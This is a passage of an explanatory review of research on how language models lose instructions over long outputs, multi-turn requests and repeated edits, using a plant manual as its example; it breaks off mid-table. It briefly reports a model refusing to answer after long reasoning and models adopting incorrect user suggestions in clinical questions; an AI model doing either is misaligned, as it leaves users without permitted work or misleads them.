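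Finding an instruction is harder when it shares no words with the passage it applies to. The NoLiMa benchmark tests this. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden to connect the two. The plant manager's brief has the same difficulty if it requires a warning before any step that could release pressure, and section 80 tells the operator to loosen the flange bolts.

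Kutomanov's review reports that 13 models did well on NoLiMa with inputs below 1,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them had lost more than half their accuracy, and GPT-4o had fallen from 99.3% to 69.7%. The manual passes 32,000 tokens around section 40.

Models also struggle to track facts that change. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to named values and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates. As Kutomanov recounts, input length did not explain this. With the length held constant, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two values to track and below 5% with 46. Larger models did better, but models with larger context windows did not. If the manager changes a pressure limit three times during the work, the old limits stay in the context and interfere with recall of the current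 one.

Newer models have improved on these scores, but their results still drop as texts get longer or tasks get harder. *Oolong* (2025) tests whether a model can combine information from all over a long text, as it would need to when counting the sections that already contain a certain warning. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.9 at 8,000 tokens and 62.4 at 128,000, while GPT-5 went from 85.6 to 46.4. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on 9 of 12 tasks, but its results also dropped sharply on harder versions. Models failed mostly because they ran out of tokens while reasoning. When Opus got four times the token budget on five such questions, it sometimes ran out again, and sometimes used 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then refused to answer.

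A model that reads long inputs well may not write long outputs well. Wu and colleagues compared scores on RULER, a reading test, with scores on their own writing test and found correlations of 0.51 at 16,000 tokens and 0.66 at 32,000, though they had data from only a handful of models. One likely reason for the gap is that the questions in a reading test indicate what to look for, whereas a model writing "loosen the flange bolts" has to check, without being asked, whether the brief has a rule about pressure.

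### Which requirements last

Register, the level and tone of the language, appears to last best. In the stories that Li and colleagues checked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.004 inconsistencies of style or narration per 10,000 words, compared with 0.224 contradictions of fact. GPT-5 showed the same contrast. In Qwen3-32B the difference was much smaller, at 0.068 and 0.120. Wan and Chen found that a judge's ratings of writing quality stayed almost level from 10,000 to 100,000 words. Each finished page is an example of the register for the next, so the model can match it without using the brief. But the consistency scores measure whether the text is coherent, not whether it follows the brief, so a manual written for the wrong readers throughout could still get a perfect score for style.

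A regular format also helps. In VOLTBench, models wrote more sections, and varied less in length, when the task was a code library or a set of company profiles than when it was a story or a diary. Prohibitions may also hold up well. Kutomanov's review describes a 2026 experiment in which models had to meet formatting requirements while working on a harder task. Compliance with prohibitions hardly changed, but compliance with requirements for the end of the answer fell by up to 50%. The experiment varied the task's difficulty, not its length, so it is only indirect evidence about a 100-section manual.

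Models are less reliable at following requirements that depend on counting or on one particular place. Wu and colleagues found that models followed instructions for a single place best, those for a range slightly less well, and recurring ones, such as an event every four weeks, much worse. A recurring instruction requires the model to keep track of its position throughout the text. In VOLTBench, models followed a theme assigned to one section less well as the text grew, just as they did keywords and first letters. They are much less likely to lose the subject of a whole manual, because all the earlier sections are about it.

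The plant manager can therefore rely more on "end every section with a checklist" than on "add an emergency drill to every tenth section". The drill for section 90 is the most likely to be missing, because the nine sections before it contain no drill to copy, the instruction is more than 70,000 tokens back, and a model that stops early or skips ahead may never write section 90.

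## Does further feedback bring the output closer to what was wanted?

If section 90 of the manual lacks its emergency drill, the plant manager can ask for it. The manager doesn't have to foresee everything in the brief, because each round of comments can address whatever the last draft got wrong. If every round removed 58% of the remaining faults, about 7% would be left after three rounds.

A round of feedback removes a fault only if the manager notices it and puts it into words, and the model fixes it while keeping what was already right. If the chances of noticing, wording and fixing are 80%, 80% and 90%, a round removes about 58% of the faults. Later rounds will probably remove a smaller share, because a manager who overlooked a fault in one draft can easily overlook it in the next. The calculation also assumes that revisions introduce no new faults.

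The short tests gave little evidence that further feedback helps. People got no closer to a target headline over five prompts, and small models kept overshooting a formality target even when the user told them their exact score.

### Revealing a request in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a user reveals a request to a model only gradually. They took about 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces that together contain the same information. In one original, the user asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed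 at most one piece per turn.

The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to software tools, solving school arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of about 20 documents. Fifteen models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted every instruction ten times. On average, they scored 39% lower than when they received the complete instruction in one message. Each conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so on most tasks the models did worse despite having several chances to answer.

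Rewording the instructions caused little of the loss. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list, the models kept 95.1% of their original score.

Laban and colleagues divide the loss into aptitude and reliability. Aptitude is a model's 90th-percentile score over repeated runs of one instruction, and unreliability is the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. When the request came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, leaving good and bad runs of the same instruction about 50 points apart on a 100-point scale. The models could often still do the task, but much less consistently. Lowering the temperature to zero didn't solve this, since a single different token in an early turn can change everything that follows.

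Much of the trouble seems to start when a model answers too soon. In the coding and arithmetic tasks, conversations in which the model first proposed a full solution in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average. When the first full solution came in the last fifth, the average was 64.4. A model that answers early has to guess at details the user hasn't given yet, and those guesses stay in the context and can carry over into the next draft. Final answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction, and even correct programs were 27% longer. The comparison of early and late solutions doesn't establish that answering early lowers scores, because some problems may both prompt an early guess and be harder to solve.

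For example, the plant manager might ask for a manual and mention only later that the operators are new. The model may then add explanations to the draft it wrote for engineers, when it should have written a new one.

Newer models have the same weakness, though somewhat less severely. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 and found an average loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In September 2026, Li, Fu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on the same tasks (*What If LLMs Ate Their Words*). The size of the loss depended on the task and the model, and a high score on complete instructions did not predict a small loss. Neither retest covers the GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 models.

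### A user who never objects

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) objects that the simulated user is unrealistically passive. When the model makes a wrong assumption, the user supplies the next piece of information without correcting the error. The model may then treat the new message as approval of its draft.

Their remedy is a second model, called a mediator, that reads the conversation and rewrites everything the user has asked for as one complete request. The original model then answers that request. The mediator follows a few rules based on earlier failures, such as not treating a draft as satisfactory unless the user has explicitly approved it. The table gives average scores on four of the six tasks.

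| Model | Complete instruction | In pieces | In pieces, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

Rewriting recovered 55% to 62% of the loss. An ordinary summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o mini's score only from 53.6 to 54.7, and a memory system that stored facts about the user raised it to 56.5.

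By the last turn in this benchmark, the user has revealed every piece of the request, and a plain list of those pieces is enough for 95% of the original score. This doesn't fit Liu and colleagues' further argument that larger models and better training can't close the gap because the conversation lacks the information needed to work out what the user means. Training can also help. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer requests given in pieces as they would answer complete ones, and the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

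The narrower objection about the passive user is sound. Laban's experiment shows that spreading requirements over several messages is worse than stating them together, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a manager reads each draft and points out what is wrong. The mediator experiment doesn't test this either, because software does the rewriting and the user still never objects. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) comes a little closer, with conversations in which the user corrects conditions that were wrong at first, but those errors are in the user's request rather than the model's draft.

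An active overseer might do better than the simulated user by catching wrong assumptions early, or do worse by changing their mind or being mistaken. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on clinical questions. Models that had declined to choose an answer switched to correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, up to 50%. A manager who wrongly believes that the outlet valve closes first may therefore get a manual that repeats the mistake.

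### Comments on a full report

The closest tests of an active overseer use deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how five such agents revised reports in response to comments. Experts wrote a checklist of what each report should cover, and a model turned one missing item into a natural-sounding request. The agents, which included OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, carried out more than 90% of these requests. But most revised reports covered less of the checklist than the originals, because the agents dropped or weakened an average of 31% of the items they had already covered.

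Further feedback didn't reliably bring the output closer to what was wanted. Perplexity's Sonar agent satisfied 90% of the requests in its second draft, but its fourth draft satisfied only 66% of all the requests made up to that point, even though the earlier comments were still in its context.

Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues got better results with broader comments in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026). They gave the agent two or three themes to research further, based on everything its report had missed. In a separate condition, they told the agent only to reflect on its report and revise it. The table gives average scores out of 100 on 50 tasks.

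| Model | First draft | After reflection only | After one round of comments | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

Reflection alone barely helped, which is further evidence against just telling a model to "try again". One round of comments helped every model, but a second round helped only DeepSeek-V4-Flash much and made GPT-4.1's output worse.

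A little algebra shows why progress can stop. Let s be the share of requirements that a draft meets, f the share of unmet requirements that a revision fixes, and b the share of met requirements that it breaks. The next draft meets

s′ = s + f(1 − s) − bs

and improvement stops when s reaches f/(f + b). In the second round of comments, GPT-4.1 fixed 27% of the unmet criteria and broke 24% of the met ones, which puts the ceiling at 54%. Its draft already met 62%, so the revision made it worse, at 59%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fixed 32% and broke only 9%, for a ceiling of 78%, and rose from 71% to 75%. With those rates, no number of further rounds would bring either model near 100%.

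The algebra also implies that sending comments together works better than sending them one at a time. Suppose a section meets 16 of the manager's 20 instructions, and each revision carries out 90% of the comments but breaks 10% of what was right. Commenting on one missing instruction gains 0.9 instructions on average and loses 1.6. Commenting on all four gains 3.6 for the same loss. Chen and colleagues found that when a message contained more requests, reports improved more and the agents broke less of the existing content.

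These agents rewrote the whole report every time, which gave them many chances to lose something. Models that change only part of a document can also damage the rest as the changes accumulate. On the other hand, the comments in both studies came from an expert checklist, so the simulated overseer knew exactly what was missing, while the plant manager has to find that out by reading.

### Keeping instructions over 50 turns

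A manager who asks for the manual one section at a time needs the model to keep following earlier instructions as the conversation grows. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,446 constraints taken from real chatbot conversations, such as a ban on pronouns. A simulated user asked 50 everyday questions in a row, and another model checked whether each answer met all the constraints in force. The test covered ten models with downloadable weights and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

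Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first answer and the fiftieth when one constraint was set at the start. It fell by 38% when three constraints were set together at the start, and by 63% when three were added one by one. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the models, lost at most 12%, 25% and 40% in these three cases.

The 63% exaggerates the harm of adding constraints gradually, because those conversations began with one constraint and ended with three. But even after the third was added, when both kinds of conversation had the same number of constraints, the models still did worse if the constraints had been added separately. This fits Laban's result, though the constraints here apply to a series of answers instead of a single problem.

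When the user replaced a constraint with a new one midway, accuracy returned to its first-turn level but then often fell faster. So a long conversation doesn't by itself prevent a model from following a new instruction. This suggests repeating an old instruction could also help, although the benchmark didn't test that.

Some of the decline may occur because instructions from the first turn drop out of the model's context window. But that can't explain all of it, because average accuracy still fell by 27% in conversations that mixed additions and replacements, where the constraints in force were never more than 15 turns back.

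Canaverde and colleagues gave the models no feedback and didn't ask for revisions, so their results show how often a manager would need to step in, but not how well that would work.

### Continuing or starting again

Laban's team also tested two ways of repeating the requirements within a conversation. In one, the user restated everything in a final message. In the other, every message repeated all the requirements revealed so far. The scores are averages over four tasks.

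| How the model received the requirements | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, all restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier ones repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating everything at the end of the old conversation recovered about half the loss, while giving it all in a single message in a new conversation avoided more than nine-tenths of it. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result. Since ordinary summaries helped so little in the mediator experiment, the manager should check the consolidated brief before using it.

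Removing the model's old drafts does little on its own to improve its final answer. Li and colleagues replaced all the model's earlier replies in 2,973 conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write its last answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. One likely reason is that the user's messages were still scattered, and some answered questions that had been removed.

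A single reply can still make the result much worse. In 237 conversations selected because they had gone wrong, replacing one reply improved the result in 63.7% of cases. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried about six replies per conversation and a rerun can succeed by chance. In a check on one model, replacing the reply helped more than rerunning the conversation.

Starting again also discards whatever the model had understood correctly. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, give the example of a traveller who wants a flight no earlier than 6 p.m. and an assistant that records "before 6 p.m." Every flight it then proposes will be wrong, but a rejection doesn't show which assumption is wrong. Their software estimates the probability that each assumption has ruled out what the user wants. It deletes assumptions that are very probably wrong,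 asks the user about doubtful ones and keeps the rest. It needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns to recover than the best alternative. The manager can do something similar by asking the model to list its assumptions and correcting the list before carrying it into a new session.

Continuing the conversation is safer when a request affects only one part of the work. In a translation test by Laban's team, each message added two sentences to translate, and the models did about as well as when they had the whole document at once. New sentences didn't change the correct translation of earlier ones. Similarly, the manager can ask for a missing drill in section 90, or repeat a standing instruction that the model has begun to neglect, without starting over. Continuing is riskier if the model learns late that the readers are new operators, because that changes all 100 sections.

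If the manager starts a fresh session once the manual is finished, they would need another four hours to read the new version, which may contain new faults. Starting again after only three or four sections takes much less time. The manager could correct those sections until they are right, put everything learned from the corrections into a new brief, and start the full manual in a new session with the approved sections attached as examples.

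## What happens to the rest of a document when a model changes part of it?

When the plant manager asks the model to add a missing drill to section 90, the other 99 sections should not change. Whether they do depends partly on how the model makes the edit. If it returns the whole manual, it has to write the other sections again, token by token, from the copy in its context window.

Copying is easy for a model, but even rare mistakes add up over 80,000 tokens. If the model copies each token correctly with a probability of 99.999%, a copy of the manual contains 0.8 errors on average and is perfect only 45% of the time. Recopying the manual for each of twenty corrections would leave about 16 errors. These errors are side effects, like the shift in formality that can come with a request for simpler wording, but they can change a pressure limit or the name of a valve.

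### Changing only the affected lines

A targeted edit avoids the copying. The model supplies a passage and its replacement, and ordinary software makes the substitution without changing any other character. The programming agent Roo Code has a tool for this called *edit_file*. According to its documentation, the tool makes the change only if the exact old text occurs once in the file. If "close the valve" occurs 30 times, the tool returns an error, and the model has to quote a longer passage that occurs only once. The model can also state how many replacements it expects, and the tool then fails if the count is different.

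This protects everything outside the quoted passage, but the tool can't check whether the model chose the right passage. The method also helps little when a request affects most of the document, such as reordering the sections.

A targeted edit can also change too little. If the manager adds a new section 12, every later section gets a new number, and the model has to update every reference to those sections. *LEDGER* (2026), a study of document-editing agents, has 1,900 test cases that range from local changes with few dependencies to reorganisations that need updates throughout the document. Many edits therefore require the model to change the parts of the document that depend on them and leave the rest alone.

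### Editing a document and undoing the edit

The most detailed measurements of this kind of damage come from DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Laban and colleagues published in April 2026. It simulates delegated work, in which a person asks a model to edit documents and checks little between steps. Its 310 work environments cover 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, a set of editing tasks, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the tasks don't require.

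To score an edit, researchers normally need a correct version to compare it with. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every instruction with its inverse. One environment contains the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model splits the ledger into separate files by expense category, then, in a new session, merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger. Other tasks convert the amounts to euros, or the ledger to another accounting format, and then back. Ten round trips make 20 interactions, each starting from the files the previous one produced.

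After each round trip, a program written for that domain compares the result with the original. It breaks both documents into parts so that it can ignore harmless differences. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score, and tips count for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g can lower the score sharply.

Writing 52 such programs is a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues also tested whether a language model could do the scoring. On about 4,600 pairs of documents of similar length, GPT-5.4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the programs' scores. Simple measures of how much text two documents share reached about 0.40. Model judges tended to give high ratings to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. The comparison treats the programs' scores as correct, so some of the disagreement may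 come from errors in the programs.

### Losses after 20 interactions

All 19 models lost content, and the average score after 20 interactions was about 50 out of 100. The table shows six of them.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
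| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

Short tests can hide large differences. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip and 16 points apart after ten.

The results also vary widely between domains. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python code was the only domain for which most models were ready, and 17 of the 19 models preserved its content almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was ready for 11 of the 52 domains. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 did modestly better on repetitive documents full of numbers than on ordinary prose. A plant manual contains both regular checklists and long explanations.

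### A few severe failures

GPT-5.4's final score corresponds to an average loss of about 1.7% per interaction, since 0.983²⁰ is roughly 0.71. The actual damage is neither gradual nor evenly spread across interactions.

The losses slow down. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first two interactions and 0.6 in the last two. Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions for four models. At a constant loss of 1.7% per interaction, GPT-5.4 would have ended with a score of about 19, but it ended with 58.7. All four models were still losing content at that point.

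Repetition probably explains much of the slowdown. Most environments have fewer than ten tasks, so the later round trips repeat earlier ones. When GPT-5.4 made the same round trip ten times, its final score was 87.1, compared with 66.9 when the tasks varied. A manager seldom asks for the same change twice, so the faster early losses are probably closer to what would happen in real work.

The losses also come in bursts. Laban and colleagues count a round trip as a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points. These failures caused 81% of GPT-5.4's total losses, although 45% of its runs had none. In the runs that did have them, they lowered the score by about 48 points on average.

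Better models have fewer critical failures and lose less to them, but the damage is still severe. Critical failures occurred in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and took about 50 points off those runs' scores. For GPT-4o, the figures were 96% and about 93 points. Smaller drops accounted for only 3 to 8 points per run in every model. So a manager who finds the first few edits flawless can't assume the next one will be.

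Models can damage a document by deleting content or by corrupting it, meaning that the content is still there but wrong. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting elements, such as ledger entries, in 38 of the domains. Let c be the share of the original number of elements that remains, capped at 1, and s the score on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

deletion = 1 − c

corruption = c − s

If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90 and scores 0.70, deletion accounts for 0.10 of the 0.30 loss and corruption for the other 0.20. By this measure, deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss in GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, the two weakest models, but only 22% to 27% in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The measure understates deletion when a model drops ten entries and invents ten others, because the total stays the same. When Laban and colleagues sorted individual failures by type, the gap between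 models was narrower, with deletion making up 43% of GPT-4o's failures and 28% of Claude Opus 4.6's. Corruption is harder for an overseer to notice than deletion because it doesn't make the document shorter.

### Longer documents and unneeded files

To measure the effect of length, Laban and colleagues cut one document from each of five domains down to several sizes. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000.

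The score is roughly the share of the content that survives. Documents that were ten times as long lost nearly five times the share, or about 47 times as much content, so each line was at greater risk in a longer document. The exact ratio is uncertain because the test covered only five documents and one model. The plant manual is eight times as long as the longest of these documents, so having a model rewrite all of it for every correction looks like a bad idea.

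Unneeded files also lower scores more as the work goes on. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 after 20. The other three models in this comparison gained between 3 and 8 points by the end.

### How closely the test resembles real editing

The tasks in DELEGATE-52 are unusual, since bookkeepers aren't normally asked to split a ledger, merge it again, and repeat the round trip nine more times. More importantly for the plant manager, Laban and colleagues chose tasks that transform existing content, such as splitting the ledger, which moves every entry. They excluded tasks that only add content. The benchmark therefore measures how well content survives reorganisation, and is weaker evidence of what happens to 99 sections when a model adds a drill to the hundredth.

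Round-trip scores can also make a model look better than it is, since a half-finished edit is easier to undo. GPT-5.4, as a judge, classified 17% of the steps as partly carried out. But each score covers two edits, either of which could have caused the damage, so a single edit loses less than a round trip.

Nobody checks the documents between interactions either. At best, an overseer who spotted every critical failure and restored the previous version could avoid about four-fifths of GPT-5.4's losses, provided the next attempt went well.

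Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python code, but this did not reduce the damage. All four models did worse with the tools than when they wrote out the edited documents directly, by an average of 6 points after 20 interactions. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 with the tools and 71.5 without them.

The models had no search-and-replace command, so this isn't a test of targeted edits. They could make precise changes by writing a program, but GPT-5.4 relied on writing out files by hand in 49% of tasks and GPT-5.1 in 81%. A search-and-replace command might not have helped much anyway, because tasks such as splitting a ledger by category require the model to decide where each entry belongs.

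In May 2026, Microsoft, where Laban and colleagues work, responded to the attention the paper received with a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test that doesn't measure whether users get their work done. It puts the loss for strong models at 19% to 34% over 20 interactions, and below 1% for Python. Microsoft adds that the tools were basic and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checks and specialised software. That is plausible, but Microsoft gives no measurements of how much these systems help.

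Newer models will probably do better too. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7 after 20 interactions, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. The next few generations may close much of the remaining gap, although a score of 98 in every domain is a demanding target.

### Newer agents and narrower requests

Later benchmarks come closer to ordinary office work. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 210 tasks involving Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. A program checked whether the agent had followed the instruction and left specified content outside the request, such as other worksheets, intact. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex agent with written guidance for each file type, passed 67.1% of the tasks.

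GPT-5.5's pass rate depended heavily on the software around it. The model passed 52.4% of the tasks when it worked through a plain command line, and 13.8% with a fixed set of document commands. This supports Microsoft's caution about drawing conclusions from basic tools, but it doesn't show that better tools solve the problem, since the best combination still failed a third of the tasks. Jiang and colleagues identify destructive editing as one of three main causes of failure, where the agent makes a local change but breaks something in the file's structure, such as a formula, a heading level or a table.

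The most encouraging results come from small, well-defined requests. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 642 editing tasks in Microsoft Word, such as making one word bold or inserting a chart and labelling it. A program checked the requested change and some of what should have stayed the same, such as the surrounding text or the number of paragraphs. Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running Claude Opus 5, passed 87.1% of the tasks. Three people who did the same tasks averaged 82.8%.

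Claude Opus 5 failed 83 tasks, and in 59 of them it produced a valid but incorrect document. Most of these documents had the wrong setting or internal structure where the agent was supposed to make the change. Only one had an unrequested change as its main fault, and four had a change in the wrong place. Those five cases make up 0.8% of all tasks.

At that rate, a manager who made 100 small requests would have a 54% chance of at least one stray change. The true figure could be higher, because Park and colleagues used small artificial documents, checked only selected properties and gave each faulty document a single label. They also started every task with a fresh document, so their results don't show whether damage builds up over a series of requests.

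Targeted edits are not the only possible reason these results differ from DELEGATE-52's. Claude Opus 5 is also a newer model, the requests were much narrower, and the agents could choose how to edit. None of the three benchmarks compares one model on the same tasks with and without a targeted-edit tool, and none covers the GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 models.

There is still a good reason to prefer targeted edits for small corrections, because text the model doesn't rewrite can't pick up copying errors. The manager can get a similar benefit by having the model keep each section in its own file. A correction to section 90 then gives the model no reason to write to the other 99 files, and even rewriting all of section 90 covers only about 800 tokens. The model still has to search the other files for anything that depends on the change, such as a reference in section 12 to the drill in section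 90.

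## What do planning, automatic checks and direct editing add?

Keeping each section of the manual in its own file protects the other 99 when the plant manager asks for a correction to one. The manager can divide the work even earlier by having the model draft an outline, approving it, and then having the model write one section at a time. This is still steering by instruction, but the manager gives some of the instructions before the model has written any prose that might need correcting.

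### Approving an outline

An outline with 30 words for each of the 100 sections would be 3,000 words. The manager could read it in about 13 minutes, compared with more than four hours for the manual. Approving the outline unchanged conveys only one yes-or-no choice, but every correction adds to the brief. If the outline omits the order of the valves, the manager can add it in a sentence before the model writes any of the sections that depend on it.

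Mistakes in an outline get harder to fix later. *Planning Beyond Text* (2026) notes that early errors in outline-based writing often carry over into later steps, and that a rigid outline makes complex revisions difficult.

Approving an outline also achieves little if the text then departs from it. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) at Pageshift Entertainment trained a model on about 6,000 public-domain books to expand a prompt into a short preview, then a plan for the whole book, then chapter plans and prose. They scored how well each stage followed the previous one on a scale from 1 to 7 and converted the scores to percentages, with 1 as 0% and 7 as 100%.

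| Stage | Original fiction | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to preview | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| Preview to book plan | 54.2% | 28.1% |
| Book plan to first chapter | 39.2% | 31.1% |

Someone who approved only the preview would have approved something close to the request, but could still have received a rather different book. The last row may look worse than it is, since a first chapter can carry out only part of a plan for a whole book. Chapters followed their own detailed plans better, but the score fell from 73.1% for the first chapter to 65.4% for the second and 50.8% for the last. The manager should therefore check the most detailed plan, which the model writes from, as well as the overview.

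The decline happened even though the model still attended heavily to its plans in late chapters. On average, about half of its attention while writing a chapter went to the plans and other earlier material. So a high attention weight on an instruction doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. These scores come from a specialised model trained on old novels. A general-purpose model with more training in following instructions would probably keep closer to a plan.

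A good outline may not produce a good text. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) compared seven writing methods and found that the ranking of their outlines only moderately matched the ranking of their finished texts. The evidence is thin because Song scored only a handful of finished texts and used the same model as writer and judge.

Sometimes the model is right to depart from the outline. *Nomad* (2026) describes an agent that explores data and reports what it finds. In one example, the outline called for a chart, but when the model reached that section, it left the chart out because the evidence didn't contain enough exact values to plot.

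### Writing one section at a time

The 2024 paper *LongWriter* introduced an early version of this method, called AgentWrite. The model first lists the paragraphs it will write, giving each a main point and a word count of 200 to 1,000. It then writes them one by one, and each time receives the original request, the whole plan and everything written so far.

AgentWrite raised GPT-4o's longest output from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. For requests of 4,000 words or more, its score for matching the requested length rose from 5.6 to 86.8 out of 100, on a scale where a text one third of the requested length scores zero. Ratings for breadth and depth rose by 5%, while those for coherence and clarity fell by 2%. Some of the longer texts repeated points from earlier paragraphs or summarised too often.

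When GPT-4o wrote all the paragraphs in parallel, without seeing the others, coherence fell by 6%, because paragraphs written separately can contradict each other. In the valve example, suppose the outline doesn't say which valve to close first, and the model again picks the inlet, outlet and drain valves with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If it writes sections 12 and 71 separately, they name the same valve only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). If it can see section 12 when it writes section 71, it can name the same valve.

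Writing each section in a separate session keeps the brief prominent. Each session starts with the 800-token brief and a 4,000-token outline, so the brief makes up 17% of the text at that point, instead of shrinking to 1% by section 100.

Newer methods give the model a short record of the earlier sections instead of their full text. Wan and Chen compared several of them with writing a 10,000-word story in a single response. The table shows the number of contradictions per 10,000 words.

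| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| Outline, then chapters with a running summary | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Outline, then chapters with a structured record | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| StoryWriter (several agents, compressed history) | 11.8 | 7.7 |
| DOME (changing outline, database of facts) | 16.8 | 11.4 |

Writing in chapters therefore no longer has to make a story less unified, at least at this length, but the result depends heavily on the method. DOME made about 3,500 calls to the model per story, and its stories still had the most contradictions. The running summary and the structured record did at least as well as a single response, and judges rated their prose about as highly or higher.

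The model keeps the structured record of characters, events and unresolved plot points, and can also search and reread earlier chapters. In 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, contradictions rose from 8.4 per 10,000 words to 9.4 without the record, and to 9.8 without the tools for rereading and correcting earlier chapters. For the manual, a similar record could list each machine's name, the order of its valves and any cross-reference to a section that doesn't exist yet.

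The extra calls cost little. A 10,000-word story by DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost 2 cents in a single response and 17 cents with the structured record, and a 100,000-word story cost $1.32.

Some report-writing systems still write chapters in parallel to save time, then try to make them fit together. In *SearchArt* (2026), the model writes each chapter from the original request, that chapter's outline and the evidence selected for it, and a final pass over all the drafts makes the style and logic consistent. If the model rewrites the whole text in that pass, it can introduce the copying errors that make whole-document edits risky. *Nomad* instead uses the outline to try to prevent reports that make sense paragraph by paragraph but wander as a whole. The outline must state how each section advances the report's main argument and connects to the sections around it.

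Dividing the writing doesn't ensure that the model uses all its sources. According to *Lost-in-the-Middle in Long-Text Generation* (2025), AgentWrite tends to neglect material from the middle of long inputs. If the manager attaches the 10,000-word pump specification, naming the relevant pages in each section's outline entry would be safer.

### Rewriting the brief

A model can also reorganise the brief before anyone uses it. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested this on prompts with 1 to 20 instructions drawn at random from a pool of 22. The pool included instructions to write valid JSON (a strict data format), use exactly five bullet points, avoid the word "however" and name at least two sources. The table shows the share of individual instructions that three models followed when giving advice.

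| Model | 1 instruction | 5 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
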